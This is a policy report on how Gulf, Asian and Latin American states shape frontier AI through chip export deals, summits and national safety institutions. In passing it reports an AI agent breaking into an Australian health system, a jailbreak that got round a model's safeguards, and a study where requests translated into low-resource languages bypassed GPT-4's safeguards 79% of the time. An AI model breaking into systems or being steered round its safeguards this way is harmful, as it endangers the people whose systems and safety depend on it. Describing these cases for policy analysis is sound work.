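The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which foreign buyers may receive advanced AI chips. A licence covers particular recipients and users, and BIS can attach conditions to it. US law still applies to the chips after the sale, so a Riyadh company would need American permission to resell them to a firm in Cairo.

The American government keeps its influence over Gulf data centres long after the first chips arrive. Delivered chips keep working even if BIS refuses the next shipment, but frontier model developers want new chips every few years, so a data centre that can't buy the next generation will lose its best customers. Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, makes weaker chips, and a Gulf buyer who chose them would risk losing access to Nvidia's.

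### From the May 2025 agreements to the July 2026 rule

During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and UAE governments announced a technology partnership and a data-centre campus that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts. It would start with a 1-gigawatt data centre, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). A week later, G42 and partners including OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank, Nvidia and Cisco launched that first gigawatt as Stargate UAE. Its first 200 megawatts, using Nvidia's GB300 systems, were due in 2026, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025). The full campus could draw power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

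In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

In November 2025 the U.S. Commerce Department let G42 and HUMAIN, the Saudi state's AI company, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. In May 2026 the UAE's ambassador in Washington confirmed that the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had reached the country.

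On 10 July 2026 BIS replaced case-by-case licensing for some buyers in the UAE with a list. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) treats recipients very differently from one another.

| Recipient in the UAE | Can it receive advanced AI chips without a licence? |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes, with no end date |
| G42 and Core42, its cloud company | Yes, until 6 April 2027 |
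| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes, with no end date |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones and government contractors | No |

A federal ministry can therefore buy chips for its own servers as freely as Microsoft can. ADNOC, the state oil company, would need a licence, and so would a contractor buying chips to run the ministry's system. Unlisted companies can ask to join the list, and the Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days.

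The rule also moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a favoured category in American export law. BIS doesn't currently enforce chip licensing for other countries in that group, but it wrote an exception to keep licensing for the UAE. The UAE is now in a better category than Saudi Arabia, which the rule doesn't cover, but it still has less freedom to buy AI chips than the rest of the group.

### The war and the campus

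War between Iran and the United States and Israel began in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf neighbours that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region had not fully recovered in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and appeared to show its location on a map. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed.

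Six people told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising the plan. Four of them expected the 5 gigawatts to be spread across sites around the country instead of built on a single 10-square-mile campus. Officials were considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish how much the changes would raise costs or delay construction, though its sources expected the first phase to go ahead with extra protection.

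The UAE's alliance with the United States made the campus a target, but it also helped the country get chips. BIS justified the July rule partly by citing the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran.

Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* that by 8 December G42's data-centre company, Khazna, had finished the first two buildings, which are meant to hold 200 megawatts of computing. The buildings were only entering commissioning, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, so Stargate UAE was not yet running. The UAE's embassy had advertised 500 megawatts for 2026. G42 does have working supercomputers elsewhere in the country.

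Saudi Arabia has less capacity under American approval, but some of it is in use. AMD systems were serving HUMAIN's customers by the end of August (TradeArabia, *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026). HUMAIN and its partner DataVolt have started work on the first 100 megawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea (MEED, *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*, 2026). In October HUMAIN announced up to 84 megawatts more with Nvidia, including 50 for an unnamed American customer (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). HUMAIN's target of more than 6 gigawatts, which Al Eqtisadiah reported in September, is still mostly a plan.

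### From 200 megawatts to a training run

The calculation below estimates how much frontier AI the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi could produce. Developers no longer publish how much computing their best models take to train, so the calculation assumes a training run of 10^27 operations. That is a hundred times the threshold in the EU's AI Act and about twice the outside estimates for the largest runs of 2025.

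| Step | Assumption or result |
|---|---|
| Power for computing equipment | 200 megawatts |
| Power per GB300 chip, with its share of the server and network | 2 kilowatts |
| Number of chips | 100,000 |
| Speed of one GB300 compared with an H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023 | 2.5 times |
| H100 equivalents | 250,000 |
| Useful operations per second per H100 (40% of a peak of 10^15) | 4 × 10^14 |
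| Operations in 90 days | 7.8 × 10^26 |
| Share of a run of 10^27 operations | 78% |

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an estimate based on satellite images and company statements, puts the same buildings at 253,000 H100 equivalents and $7.6 billion. The power-per-chip figure is the weakest step. According to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), HUMAIN expects 84 megawatts to supply about 27,000 chips, which is 3.1 kilowatts each. At that rate the Abu Dhabi buildings would hold about 64,000 chips, and the share would fall to about 50%. However, HUMAIN's order includes a later generation that uses more power, and the 84 megawatts may include cooling.

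The 35,000 chips that G42 could buy under the November licence would supply 27% of what is needed for the run and fill only about a third of the first two buildings. They would be enough to train a good model but not to compete with the leaders. Epoch AI also cites reports that G42, Oracle or both may buy up to 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year. If that cap still applied after the July rule, filling the whole gigawatt would take about five years at 2 kilowatts a chip, or somewhat less with newer chips that draw more power.

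Epoch AI expects the site to reach its full gigawatt by January 2028, with computing capacity equivalent to 2.02 million H100 chips. Capacity would grow eightfold while power grows fivefold, because Epoch AI assumes that later chips do more work per megawatt. Under the table's assumptions, the site could then complete six training runs of 10^27 operations every 90 days, though frontier runs will probably be larger by then.

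OpenAI, the expected user, may do little training there. The launch announcement stressed fast responses for users, and running a finished model for millions of people takes a lot of computing. The estimate also leaves out the experiments that come before a final training run, which can use more computing than the run itself. A country that hosted 78% of a training run would therefore still host only part of the computing a leading developer needs.

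### What the published conditions cover

Nearly all of the published conditions are security rules, which control who can get access to the chips and models. They are meant to keep out, for example, smugglers or a Chinese laboratory using a front company. Safety rules, which are easily confused with them, cover what a model does, even when an approved customer runs it on legally purchased chips.

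The November approvals imposed "rigorous security and reporting requirements" on both G42 and HUMAIN, but the Commerce Department's statement doesn't list them. To let Americans check its chips, G42 is testing a system it calls the Common Operating Picture, which records every job on a cluster and uses cryptography to make the records hard to fake. American officials could then see in real time which organisations are using the chips, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, has praised the system and calls it voluntary.

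Suppose a trading company in Dubai rents 500 chips and secretly passes the computing time to a laboratory in Shanghai. The Common Operating Picture would correctly record the Dubai company's verified identity, the number of chips and the hours. To find the laboratory, an investigator would have to look into the company's owners, payments and unusual demand for computing. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE for this kind of work, but one office can't examine every customer of a gigawatt campus.

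The most explicit conditions limit Chinese access. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China needs a licence for advanced chips, even if it receives them in the UAE or Singapore, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. The July list doesn't override the separate American bans on particular users and uses. The two sides have good reason to distrust each other on this point. In 2024 the chairmen of two US House committees warned that technology from Microsoft's partnership with G42 could reach the Chinese Communist Party. G42's chief executive had already said that the UAE "cannot work with both sides", but other large Emirati companies still have both Chinese and American partners, according to Ray and colleagues.

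In May 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that American companies would operate the data centres and offer "American-managed cloud services throughout the region", according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1*. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE, but the July rule requires G42 and Core42 to "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply to stay on the list. BIS didn't define the phrase, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out. G42 has discussed selling a majority stake to American investors or setting up a new American company, according to MENA Startup Digest's *G42 Considers US Ownership Structure to Secure Advanced AI Chip Access*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

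Another condition is financial. The UAE reaffirmed its promise to match its spending at home with investment in American AI infrastructure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

The July rule sets no conditions on testing models, reporting AI accidents or limiting what a model may do. The full terms of the November licences aren't public, so they might include such a condition, but the Commerce Department presented their reporting duty alongside security. The closest thing to a safety condition is in a 2024 agreement between Microsoft and G42, which both governments helped to shape. The embassy's summary lists the agreement's four subjects as cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and "responsible AI", but doesn't give the standard for responsible AI.

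If an agent running in Abu Dhabi broke into an Emirati hospital's computers, as an OpenAI agent did with an Australian health system's in June, the published chip rules would not require OpenAI or G42 to tell anyone. The UAE's December decree-law wouldn't either, because it covers only federal bodies. This gap could grow in Saudi Arabia if the Kingdom adopts its draft law on data embassies, because HUMAIN's unnamed American customer might then be able to run its 50 megawatts of capacity under American law.

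### Losing access to the models

A country with its own chips still needs AI models to run on them. The best models belong to a few American companies, which seldom give customers a copy. Most customers use the models over the internet, so they can lose access long before a data centre wears out.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Within days the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", and Anthropic withdrew both models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models* (2026). Read literally, the order covered a Canadian engineer in San Francisco as well as a ministry in Abu Dhabi, and it made no exception for allies. The order was an export control directive, which falls under the same branch of law that governs chips. The department gave Anthropic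 no details of the security concern, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US bans Anthropic from exporting most advanced AI systems to other countries*.

Anthropic believed the US order blocking foreign access to its newest models was prompted by a jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model ignores its safeguards. Officials had reportedly found ways around those safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The order was at least partly about safety, but it restricted access by nationality, and a jailbreak works equally well for an American. No other government had any part in this decision about a model's dangers.

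On 26 June Washington let Anthropic supply Mythos to some American companies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The South China Morning Post (2026), in *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, described them as "trusted" firms. The permission did not cover foreign customers. Anthropic has since put newer Fable models on public sale, so the complete cut-off was temporary.

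The withdrawal cut off customers everywhere, including in the United States, but the order targeted foreigners, and most of the recorded reactions from abroad are about dependence. Rieger (2026) wrote in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* that the decision "sent shockwaves through tech" in Canada. In India it revived calls for sovereign AI, days after the Reserve Bank had told banks to assess their exposure to cyberattacks that use frontier models. But in July S. Krishnan, India's top IT official, said that the country that had argued loudest against regulating AI was now "regulating access to certain frontier models", which he took as a sign that opinion everywhere had moved towards rules, according to Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026).

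The Gulf's investment in chips would have given it little protection against losing access to a model. An Emirati ministry that had built an agent on Fable 5 in early June would have lost the model within the week, even with a data centre full of Nvidia chips nearby. It could have run TII's Falcon or another open-weight model on those chips instead, with weaker results. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and using one would be awkward for a government that has promised to cut its AI ties with China.

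### A say over frontier AI, or American rules?

Gulf governments have bargaining power because they can quickly offer land, electricity and money, which American developers struggle to find at home. The embassy puts the UAE's total investment commitment to the United States at $1.4 trillion. If Stargate UAE reaches a gigawatt, OpenAI could not easily replace it. The UAE has already used this power well. Fourteen months after the May 2025 agreement, its government agencies could buy the best chips without a licence, which few people would have expected in 2023, when the White House was worried about G42's Chinese partners.

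The UAE has bargained for hardware and changed its own companies to get it. G42 removed Huawei's equipment and sold its Chinese investments, and it may now sell control of the company. If it does, the companies on the July list will all be American, and government agencies will be the only Emirati buyers that can get chips without a licence. Morgan Lewis expects the rule to be the template for other Gulf states, so Saudi Arabia may soon face a similar choice over HUMAIN, which would be harder to sell because the crown prince chairs it.

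The evidence so far suggests that hosting data centres makes the Gulf states followers of American rules more than it gives them a say over frontier AI. No published agreement gives the UAE or Saudi Arabia the right to test a model that runs on its soil, see a developer's own test results or be told about an accident. The June order showed that the United States can decide alone who uses a frontier model, without explaining why. This assessment would change if either state won such a right from a developer, and the July rule does not prevent them from asking for one. Vietnam already requires companies to report serious incidents, even though it has no gigawatt campus to bargain with. The UAE could write the same requirement into the contract that supplies OpenAI's electricity.

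## The New Delhi summit and other attempts to shape frontier AI norms

Few countries can bargain with American developers by offering land, electricity and money, as the Gulf states do. The others mostly try to influence frontier AI through international meetings that set norms, the shared expectations that governments and companies follow without being legally required to. India hosted the largest of these meetings, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026.

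### From safety to impact

The summit series began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where governments discussed catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced company safety commitments and a plan to link national safety institutes. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and widened the agenda to include sustainability, human rights and access to infrastructure. India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and focused mainly on getting existing AI to farmers, patients and schools. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a set of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, counts the references to AI safety in each summit's main text.

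| Summit | Endorsed by | References to "AI safety" |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 15 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 14 |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 6 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | 0 |

Britain and the United States dropped the word "safety" before India did. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and in June 2025 the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

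### The New Delhi declaration

The official list of endorsers (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) includes six of the seven states, all but Vietnam. The United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris, are also on the list, as are China and Russia. Iran, Israel and the United States endorsed the text in the same month that they went to war.

Many governments could sign the declaration because it requires almost nothing of them. They mostly "take note" of voluntary projects, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without promising to act. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety", "risk" or "frontier". In the passage closest to those topics, on "Secure and Trusted AI", governments recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. According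 to Singh and colleagues, the summit's working group on the subject had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tests and tools. The declaration has a "Trusted AI Commons" instead.

Another of the projects, the Global AI Impact Commons, is a public library of successful AI systems. One entry describes Adalat AI, a tool for Indian courtrooms that African courts are now trying out because they share India's common-law tradition. Each entry lists the money, staff and technology the project needed, so that ministries elsewhere can judge whether they could copy it. Carnegie India helped with the library, and its researchers suggest adding failures. This would be a large improvement, because a library of successes leaves out Telangana's welfare system, which officials in other countries could learn a lot from.

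### What the companies promised in New Delhi

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February. Singh and colleagues count 13 signatories. *The Big Picture* (2026), a summary by the consultancy The Asia Group, names 11 of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from abroad, and BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket from India. No Chinese developer is among the 11. Vaishnaw said there were two commitments and then numbered four, but in the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), the last two repeat the second.

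The companies promised to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their AI systems before the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. The findings should help governments make policy on jobs, skills and productivity, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*. Anyone can check whether a company has published a report, but the promise sets no minimum for what goes into it. A report with one figure for the whole of Africa would keep the promise, but it wouldn't show Kenya's labour ministry whether AI is taking over the work of junior bookkeepers in Nairobi. Outsiders also can't verify the figures, because only the company can see the conversations behind them.

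The companies also promised to improve testing for languages and cultures that existing tests cover poorly, especially in the Global South. They did not agree on a list of languages, a minimum score or a duty to publish results, so a company could truthfully report progress after adding one test in Hindi.

The Asia Group expects companies to report through the Hiroshima framework, a questionnaire for AI developers run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Companies describe their own work in the questionnaire, and nobody inspects that work.

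In July 2026 Anthropic listed its work under the New Delhi commitments, including six reports on how people use its models and the multilingual test results it publishes with new models. The first of the six reports came out in February 2025, a year before the summit, and Microsoft's estimates of AI use by country also began before the summit. Both companies were already doing what the first promise described, so it will matter more for companies that publish little.

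Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, a non-profit's review of 13 organisations, found "significant" progress on sharing usage data among the leaders. It rated the rest "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another. The review also found that the public still doesn't know how common serious incidents and other harms are, and reporting them is not part of the New Delhi commitments.

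### How Seoul compares

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, including G42 and TII, accepted a much harder task, because their own risk limits could force them to give up a model. Governments could help set those limits, according to a syndicated report on Nordot, a Japanese news platform. The commitments also included being accountable for safety work and open about it. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text in a database of AI policies. China's Zhipu AI was among the original signatories.

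| | Seoul, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 at first, 20 later | 13 |
| Main promise | Publish a safety framework and set limits on severe risks | Publish findings on use and test in more languages |
| Could it stop a release? | Yes, if the company judges the risk intolerable | No |
| Deadline | February 2025 | The Geneva summit, 2027 |
| Results | 12 published frameworks by METR's 2025 count | Reports from some companies, at least two of which had started before the summit |

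METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve published frameworks, but the count does not show whether companies comply with them. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, checked eight developers in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) and found the extent of implementation unclear at two companies that had published frameworks. Where it rated implementation as substantial, it relied on the companies' own survey answers.

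The Seoul promises have since weakened where they would restrict companies most. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July that the institute's newest index gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. Anthropic had revised its safety policy in February, dropping a promise to hold back more capable models until it had adequate safeguards. The institute wants it to undo part of the revision.

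Meanwhile the frameworks have become more detailed, in large part because of the law. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), five leading developers published fuller versions as American and European legal deadlines approached, although some still lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Anthropic now keeps one document to comply with SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, and other regulations, and a separate voluntary policy that it can change at will.

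Published safety frameworks went from a few companies' own policies to a summit pledge and then into law within about two years. The laws that now require them come from California and the EU, and none of the seven states requires them. Vietnam's and Kazakhstan's AI laws regulate systems and their uses rather than frontier developers.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has tried to influence the research behind such rules. In April 2025 its government invited more than 100 researchers from 11 countries to agree on what AI safety research should cover. They published the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* in May. It builds on the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park, and sorts research into three areas:

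- **Assessing risks** means measuring what a system can do and how much harm it could cause. Researchers need tests that give the same result in different laboratories, and evidence that results in the laboratory predict behaviour in real use.
- **Developing trustworthy systems** means specifying how a system should behave, training it to behave that way and checking that the training worked.
- **Controlling systems in use** means monitoring them after release and being able to intervene, even if a system resists.

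For an AI agent that makes bank transfers, assessment would show how often a fraudster could trick it. Development would make it harder to trick, and control would catch and reverse any bad transfers that still got through. Each area compensates for mistakes in the other two. Assessment still needs much more work, as Singapore's joint test with Korea showed when two institutes got very different safety scores from the same model.

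The Consensus was unusual in bringing together Americans and Chinese while their governments were hostile to each other. Its planning committee included Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, Max Tegmark of MIT, and Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also took part. It helped that a large machine-learning conference had brought many participants to Singapore that week, and that the organisers concentrated on work that rivals gain from sharing. An American company benefits if a Chinese one learns to detect a model that hides its abilities, because an accident in either country could hurt both.

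There is little public evidence that anyone outside Singapore has used the Consensus. Laboratories already worked on all three areas before 2025, so a new OpenAI paper on monitoring agents does not show that the Consensus had any influence. When Britain's AI Security Institute opened a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025, it published its own research agenda. Anthropic's account of its voluntary work lists the Seoul, New Delhi and G7 commitments but not the Consensus. This is weak evidence that Anthropic did not use it, because companies were not asked to make commitments under the Consensus. A grant programme organised around the three areas would be much better evidence of use, but no large funder is known to have started one. So far, the main achievement of the Consensus is that the discussion took place and produced an agreed text.

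### Other forums

Ten members founded the international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Singapore was the only one of the seven states among them. It wanted tests that work across languages, and got them by leading some of the joint exercises. India announced its own institute two months after the launch. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

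Brazil hosted the leaders of BRICS, which also includes India and the UAE, in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. In a statement on AI governance, the leaders called for the UN to lead, for fairer access to the technology, and for protection against unauthorised use of data, including payment to rights holders. The data request resembles the copyright section of Brazil's AI bill. *AI Governance at a Cross-Roads in ASEAN and BRICS* (Bernhardt, Savelli and colleagues, 2026), a report by master's students in Geneva, classes the group's commitments as non-binding soft law, so each government's domestic priorities decide what happens next. Brazil's Congress may not keep the copyright section.

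**The United Nations.** Developing countries have long preferred the UN because each has a vote there. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the Dialogue's first two meetings set for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Balaraman Ravindran, who led the committee behind India's Guidelines, is a member. The panel summarises evidence but may not tell governments what to do, and its mandate excludes military AI.

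The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published its *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in 2024, when Singapore was chairing its digital ministers' meeting. The guide closely follows the structure of Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, including its advice on human supervision. Singapore turned its own framework into a regional guide in about four years. But the guide is voluntary, and Vietnam, an ASEAN member, passed a binding law that draws much more on EU rules than on Singapore's framework.

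### Testing in many languages

Following one demand at a time makes it easier to judge whether these meetings change anything. The demand for multilingual testing came from language-technology researchers and civil society groups, who had argued for years that developers tested mainly in English. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) credits their advocacy for the New Delhi promise on multilingual testing, which it calls the first of its kind.

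Testing AI models in many languages matters for safety as well as fairness. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and gave them to GPT-4. An attacker who tried several of these languages got past the safeguards with 79% of the requests, compared with under 1% in English. GPT-4 is now old, but a developer that tests its safeguards only in English still won't find such a gap.

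Current tests are patchy. Bhatia and colleagues cite a Microsoft survey which found that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one test set. Translating English tests doesn't solve the problem. If a woman in Lucknow asks a chatbot about a cough that has lasted three weeks, it should tell her she needs a tuberculosis test, because the disease is common in India. An American test translated into Hindi might not cover tuberculosis, so a chatbot could pass without giving that advice. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project took a better approach with Samiksha, a test suite they built with India's community health workers, who know what patients ask and which words they use.

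Testing has changed a little since the summit. Anthropic reports that its tests increasingly use questions written by native speakers, who also judge the answers. It is unclear how much of this is due to the summit, since companies want customers in India anyway. Bhatia and colleagues ask for testers independent of the companies and for regular publication of detailed results, but the commitments require neither. The summit gave public support to an idea that was already gaining support, and set a date by which people will ask the companies about their progress.

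### Sharing compute

There has been much less progress on access to compute, though more governments asked for it. At New Delhi, 25 countries and international organisations endorsed a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for widening access to chips, data and models. The full declaration only takes note of the charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion global AI fund, according to The Asia Group. That is less than half of Epoch AI's cost estimate for the first two buildings of Stargate UAE.

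The measures that followed the summit are national programmes and commercial deals. India announced a target of 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026, and the latest published figure for its subsidised pool is just over 38,000. The Emirati company G42 and the American chip maker Cerebras announced a supercomputer in India for universities, start-ups and government, the closest any of these measures comes to one late-adopting state sharing compute with another. Microsoft's *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide* (2026) advertised $50 billion of investment across the Global South by the end of the decade, which the Asia Group describes as an existing commitment. Microsoft will own the data centres and charge for their use.

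The American position makes a shared pool unlikely. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, Fortune, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, rejected centralised global oversight and urged countries to build their own AI on American technology. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, argued at the same summit that every government and hospital needs control of "the turn-on and turn-off button". Four months later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign customers.

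The two demands differ mostly in cost. A chatbot with better Hindi is easier to sell in India, so a company has its own reasons to test in Hindi. Sharing compute would require billions of dollars and American export approval, and a summit declaration can't supply either.

### Did New Delhi dilute safety?

The critics have two different complaints. Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, told Nolan that people discussed child safety, national security and loss of control over AI in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of it reached the official outcome. Amnesty International is more concerned with what governments do with AI. In JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026), Amnesty objects that voluntary pledges don't replace enforceable rules on predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare, which had already caused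 families in Telangana to lose their food aid.

Defenders reply that norms last longer when more countries help to write them. They say a rule agreed by ten mostly rich countries, as in Seoul, looks like an imposition to everyone else, and a change of government in one or two of the ten can undo it. Singh and colleagues argue that New Delhi established development as a legitimate aim of AI cooperation and brought back the two governments that had refused to sign in Paris. The consultancy DGA Group, in *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), adds that even developers of leading models seemed to accept that AI must work for whole populations. Stuart Russell, who has long warned about uncontrolled AI, told Nolan that having any company commitments at all was a good sign and that he hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

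Participation matters, as the summit's defenders say, but the 2023 Bletchley Declaration suggests that it didn't require dropping safety. Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the UAE all signed that declaration, alongside China and the United States, and it warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The biggest change since then was in the position of the United States, whose delegation in New Delhi strongly opposed any mechanism for global governance of AI. India probably could not have kept a sentence about severe risks without losing the American signature. It chose the signature, which gave it a longer list of endorsers but a text with no commitments that they could break.

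In the Carnegie India collection, Tejas Bharadwaj makes a more ambitious proposal, that Switzerland, the next summit host, start talks on an international institution to audit AI models for countries that can't afford to do it themselves. It would be modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. This would help Kazakhstan or Brazil more than another declaration would. But the institution would need access to models made mostly by American companies, and the American government has already rejected global oversight.

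## Do these states build different safety institutions?

No international auditor for AI models exists yet, so each of the seven states relies on its own institutions. The table compares these institutions as of early December 2026.

| State | What the state deploys | What binds | Who tests | Who can stop a system | Is the regulator separate from the promoter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Four federal AI agents, developers not named | Decree-law for federal bodies; data law for companies | Each federal body assesses its own systems | The agency or the Cabinet | No |
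| Saudi Arabia | SDAIA runs government data systems; state-owned HUMAIN sells a language model | Data law with fines; cybersecurity controls | Organisations score themselves | SDAIA, but only under the data law | No, and SDAIA is also an operator |
| Singapore | GovTech builds most software; agents are in trials | Narrow laws; financial guidelines from October 2027 | Companies, and a safety institute without legal powers | Regulators of finance, medicine and data | No, though GovTech is a separate agency |
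| India | State welfare systems; subsidised national models | Labelling rules; orders to banks and markets | A university network with no public record of testing frontier models | Financial regulators; the IT ministry for online content | In finance, but not in the IT ministry |
| Brazil | Police facial recognition; a plan for public services | Data law; rules for elections, courts, telecoms and doctors | Companies, three of them in a sandbox | The data authority and judges | Mostly yes |
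| Vietnam | Traffic and benefits software, among others | AI law; fines unclear | Providers, with outside certifiers for some systems | The science ministry | No |
| Kazakhstan | A supercomputer and a planned national AI platform | AI law; penalties in other statutes | Owners, with an optional audit | Owners, under the AI ministry's supervision | No |

### What they share and where they part

Regulators that predate the AI boom write many of the binding rules on AI. On 30 October 2026, India's telecoms regulator issued draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecoms systems. *TRAI & AI* (Rai, 2026) presents them as a roadmap for the country. Brazil's telecoms regulator had added binding principles eighteen months earlier.

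Sandboxes are common too, though Brazil's has so far taught its regulator more about how start-ups work than about how AI systems fail.

In all seven states, the government is a large user of AI, and the rules are more lenient toward it than toward business in at least one respect. The data laws of five states exclude government bodies, let the government exempt them, or spare them fines. The AI laws of Vietnam and Kazakhstan make exceptions for security bodies. Vietnam is stricter than the rest in requiring public agencies to publish impact assessments.

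No state on the list can compel a foreign developer to submit a frontier model for testing before release. Vietnam comes closest to a general power over such companies by requiring them to report serious incidents, but this applies only after an incident has occurred.

The states differ most in who can challenge the government. Brazil's data authority and electoral court enforce rules that the government doesn't control, and India's Supreme Court has drafted its own rules for judges. An Emirati court can cancel a wrong tax bill but has no published power over the AI agent behind it. The states divide differently on testing skill. Singapore is far ahead of the other six, though it has no AI law, while Vietnam and Kazakhstan have AI laws but have published no tests.

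Most parts of these states' safety institutions are familiar from Europe, including risk classes, data authorities, sandboxes and safety institutes. The unusual feature, most of all in the Gulf, is that few people separate the official who orders a government system from the one who inspects it.

### Does concurrent building cause the pattern?

All seven states write AI rules while deploying AI, so this can't explain why their institutions differ. It could explain what the institutions share, and one way to check is to look at their age. If rapid deployment had led governments to combine promotion with regulation, the combined bodies would date from the AI push. Kazakhstan's AI ministry (2025) and the UAE's Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority (2026) do. But Saudi Arabia's SDAIA dates from 2019, and Singapore's IMDA has had both jobs since the government created it in 2016. India's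 IT ministry and its predecessors were promoting the software industry and administering the Information Technology Act long before they were asked to regulate chatbots. These three countries combined the two jobs first and added AI later.

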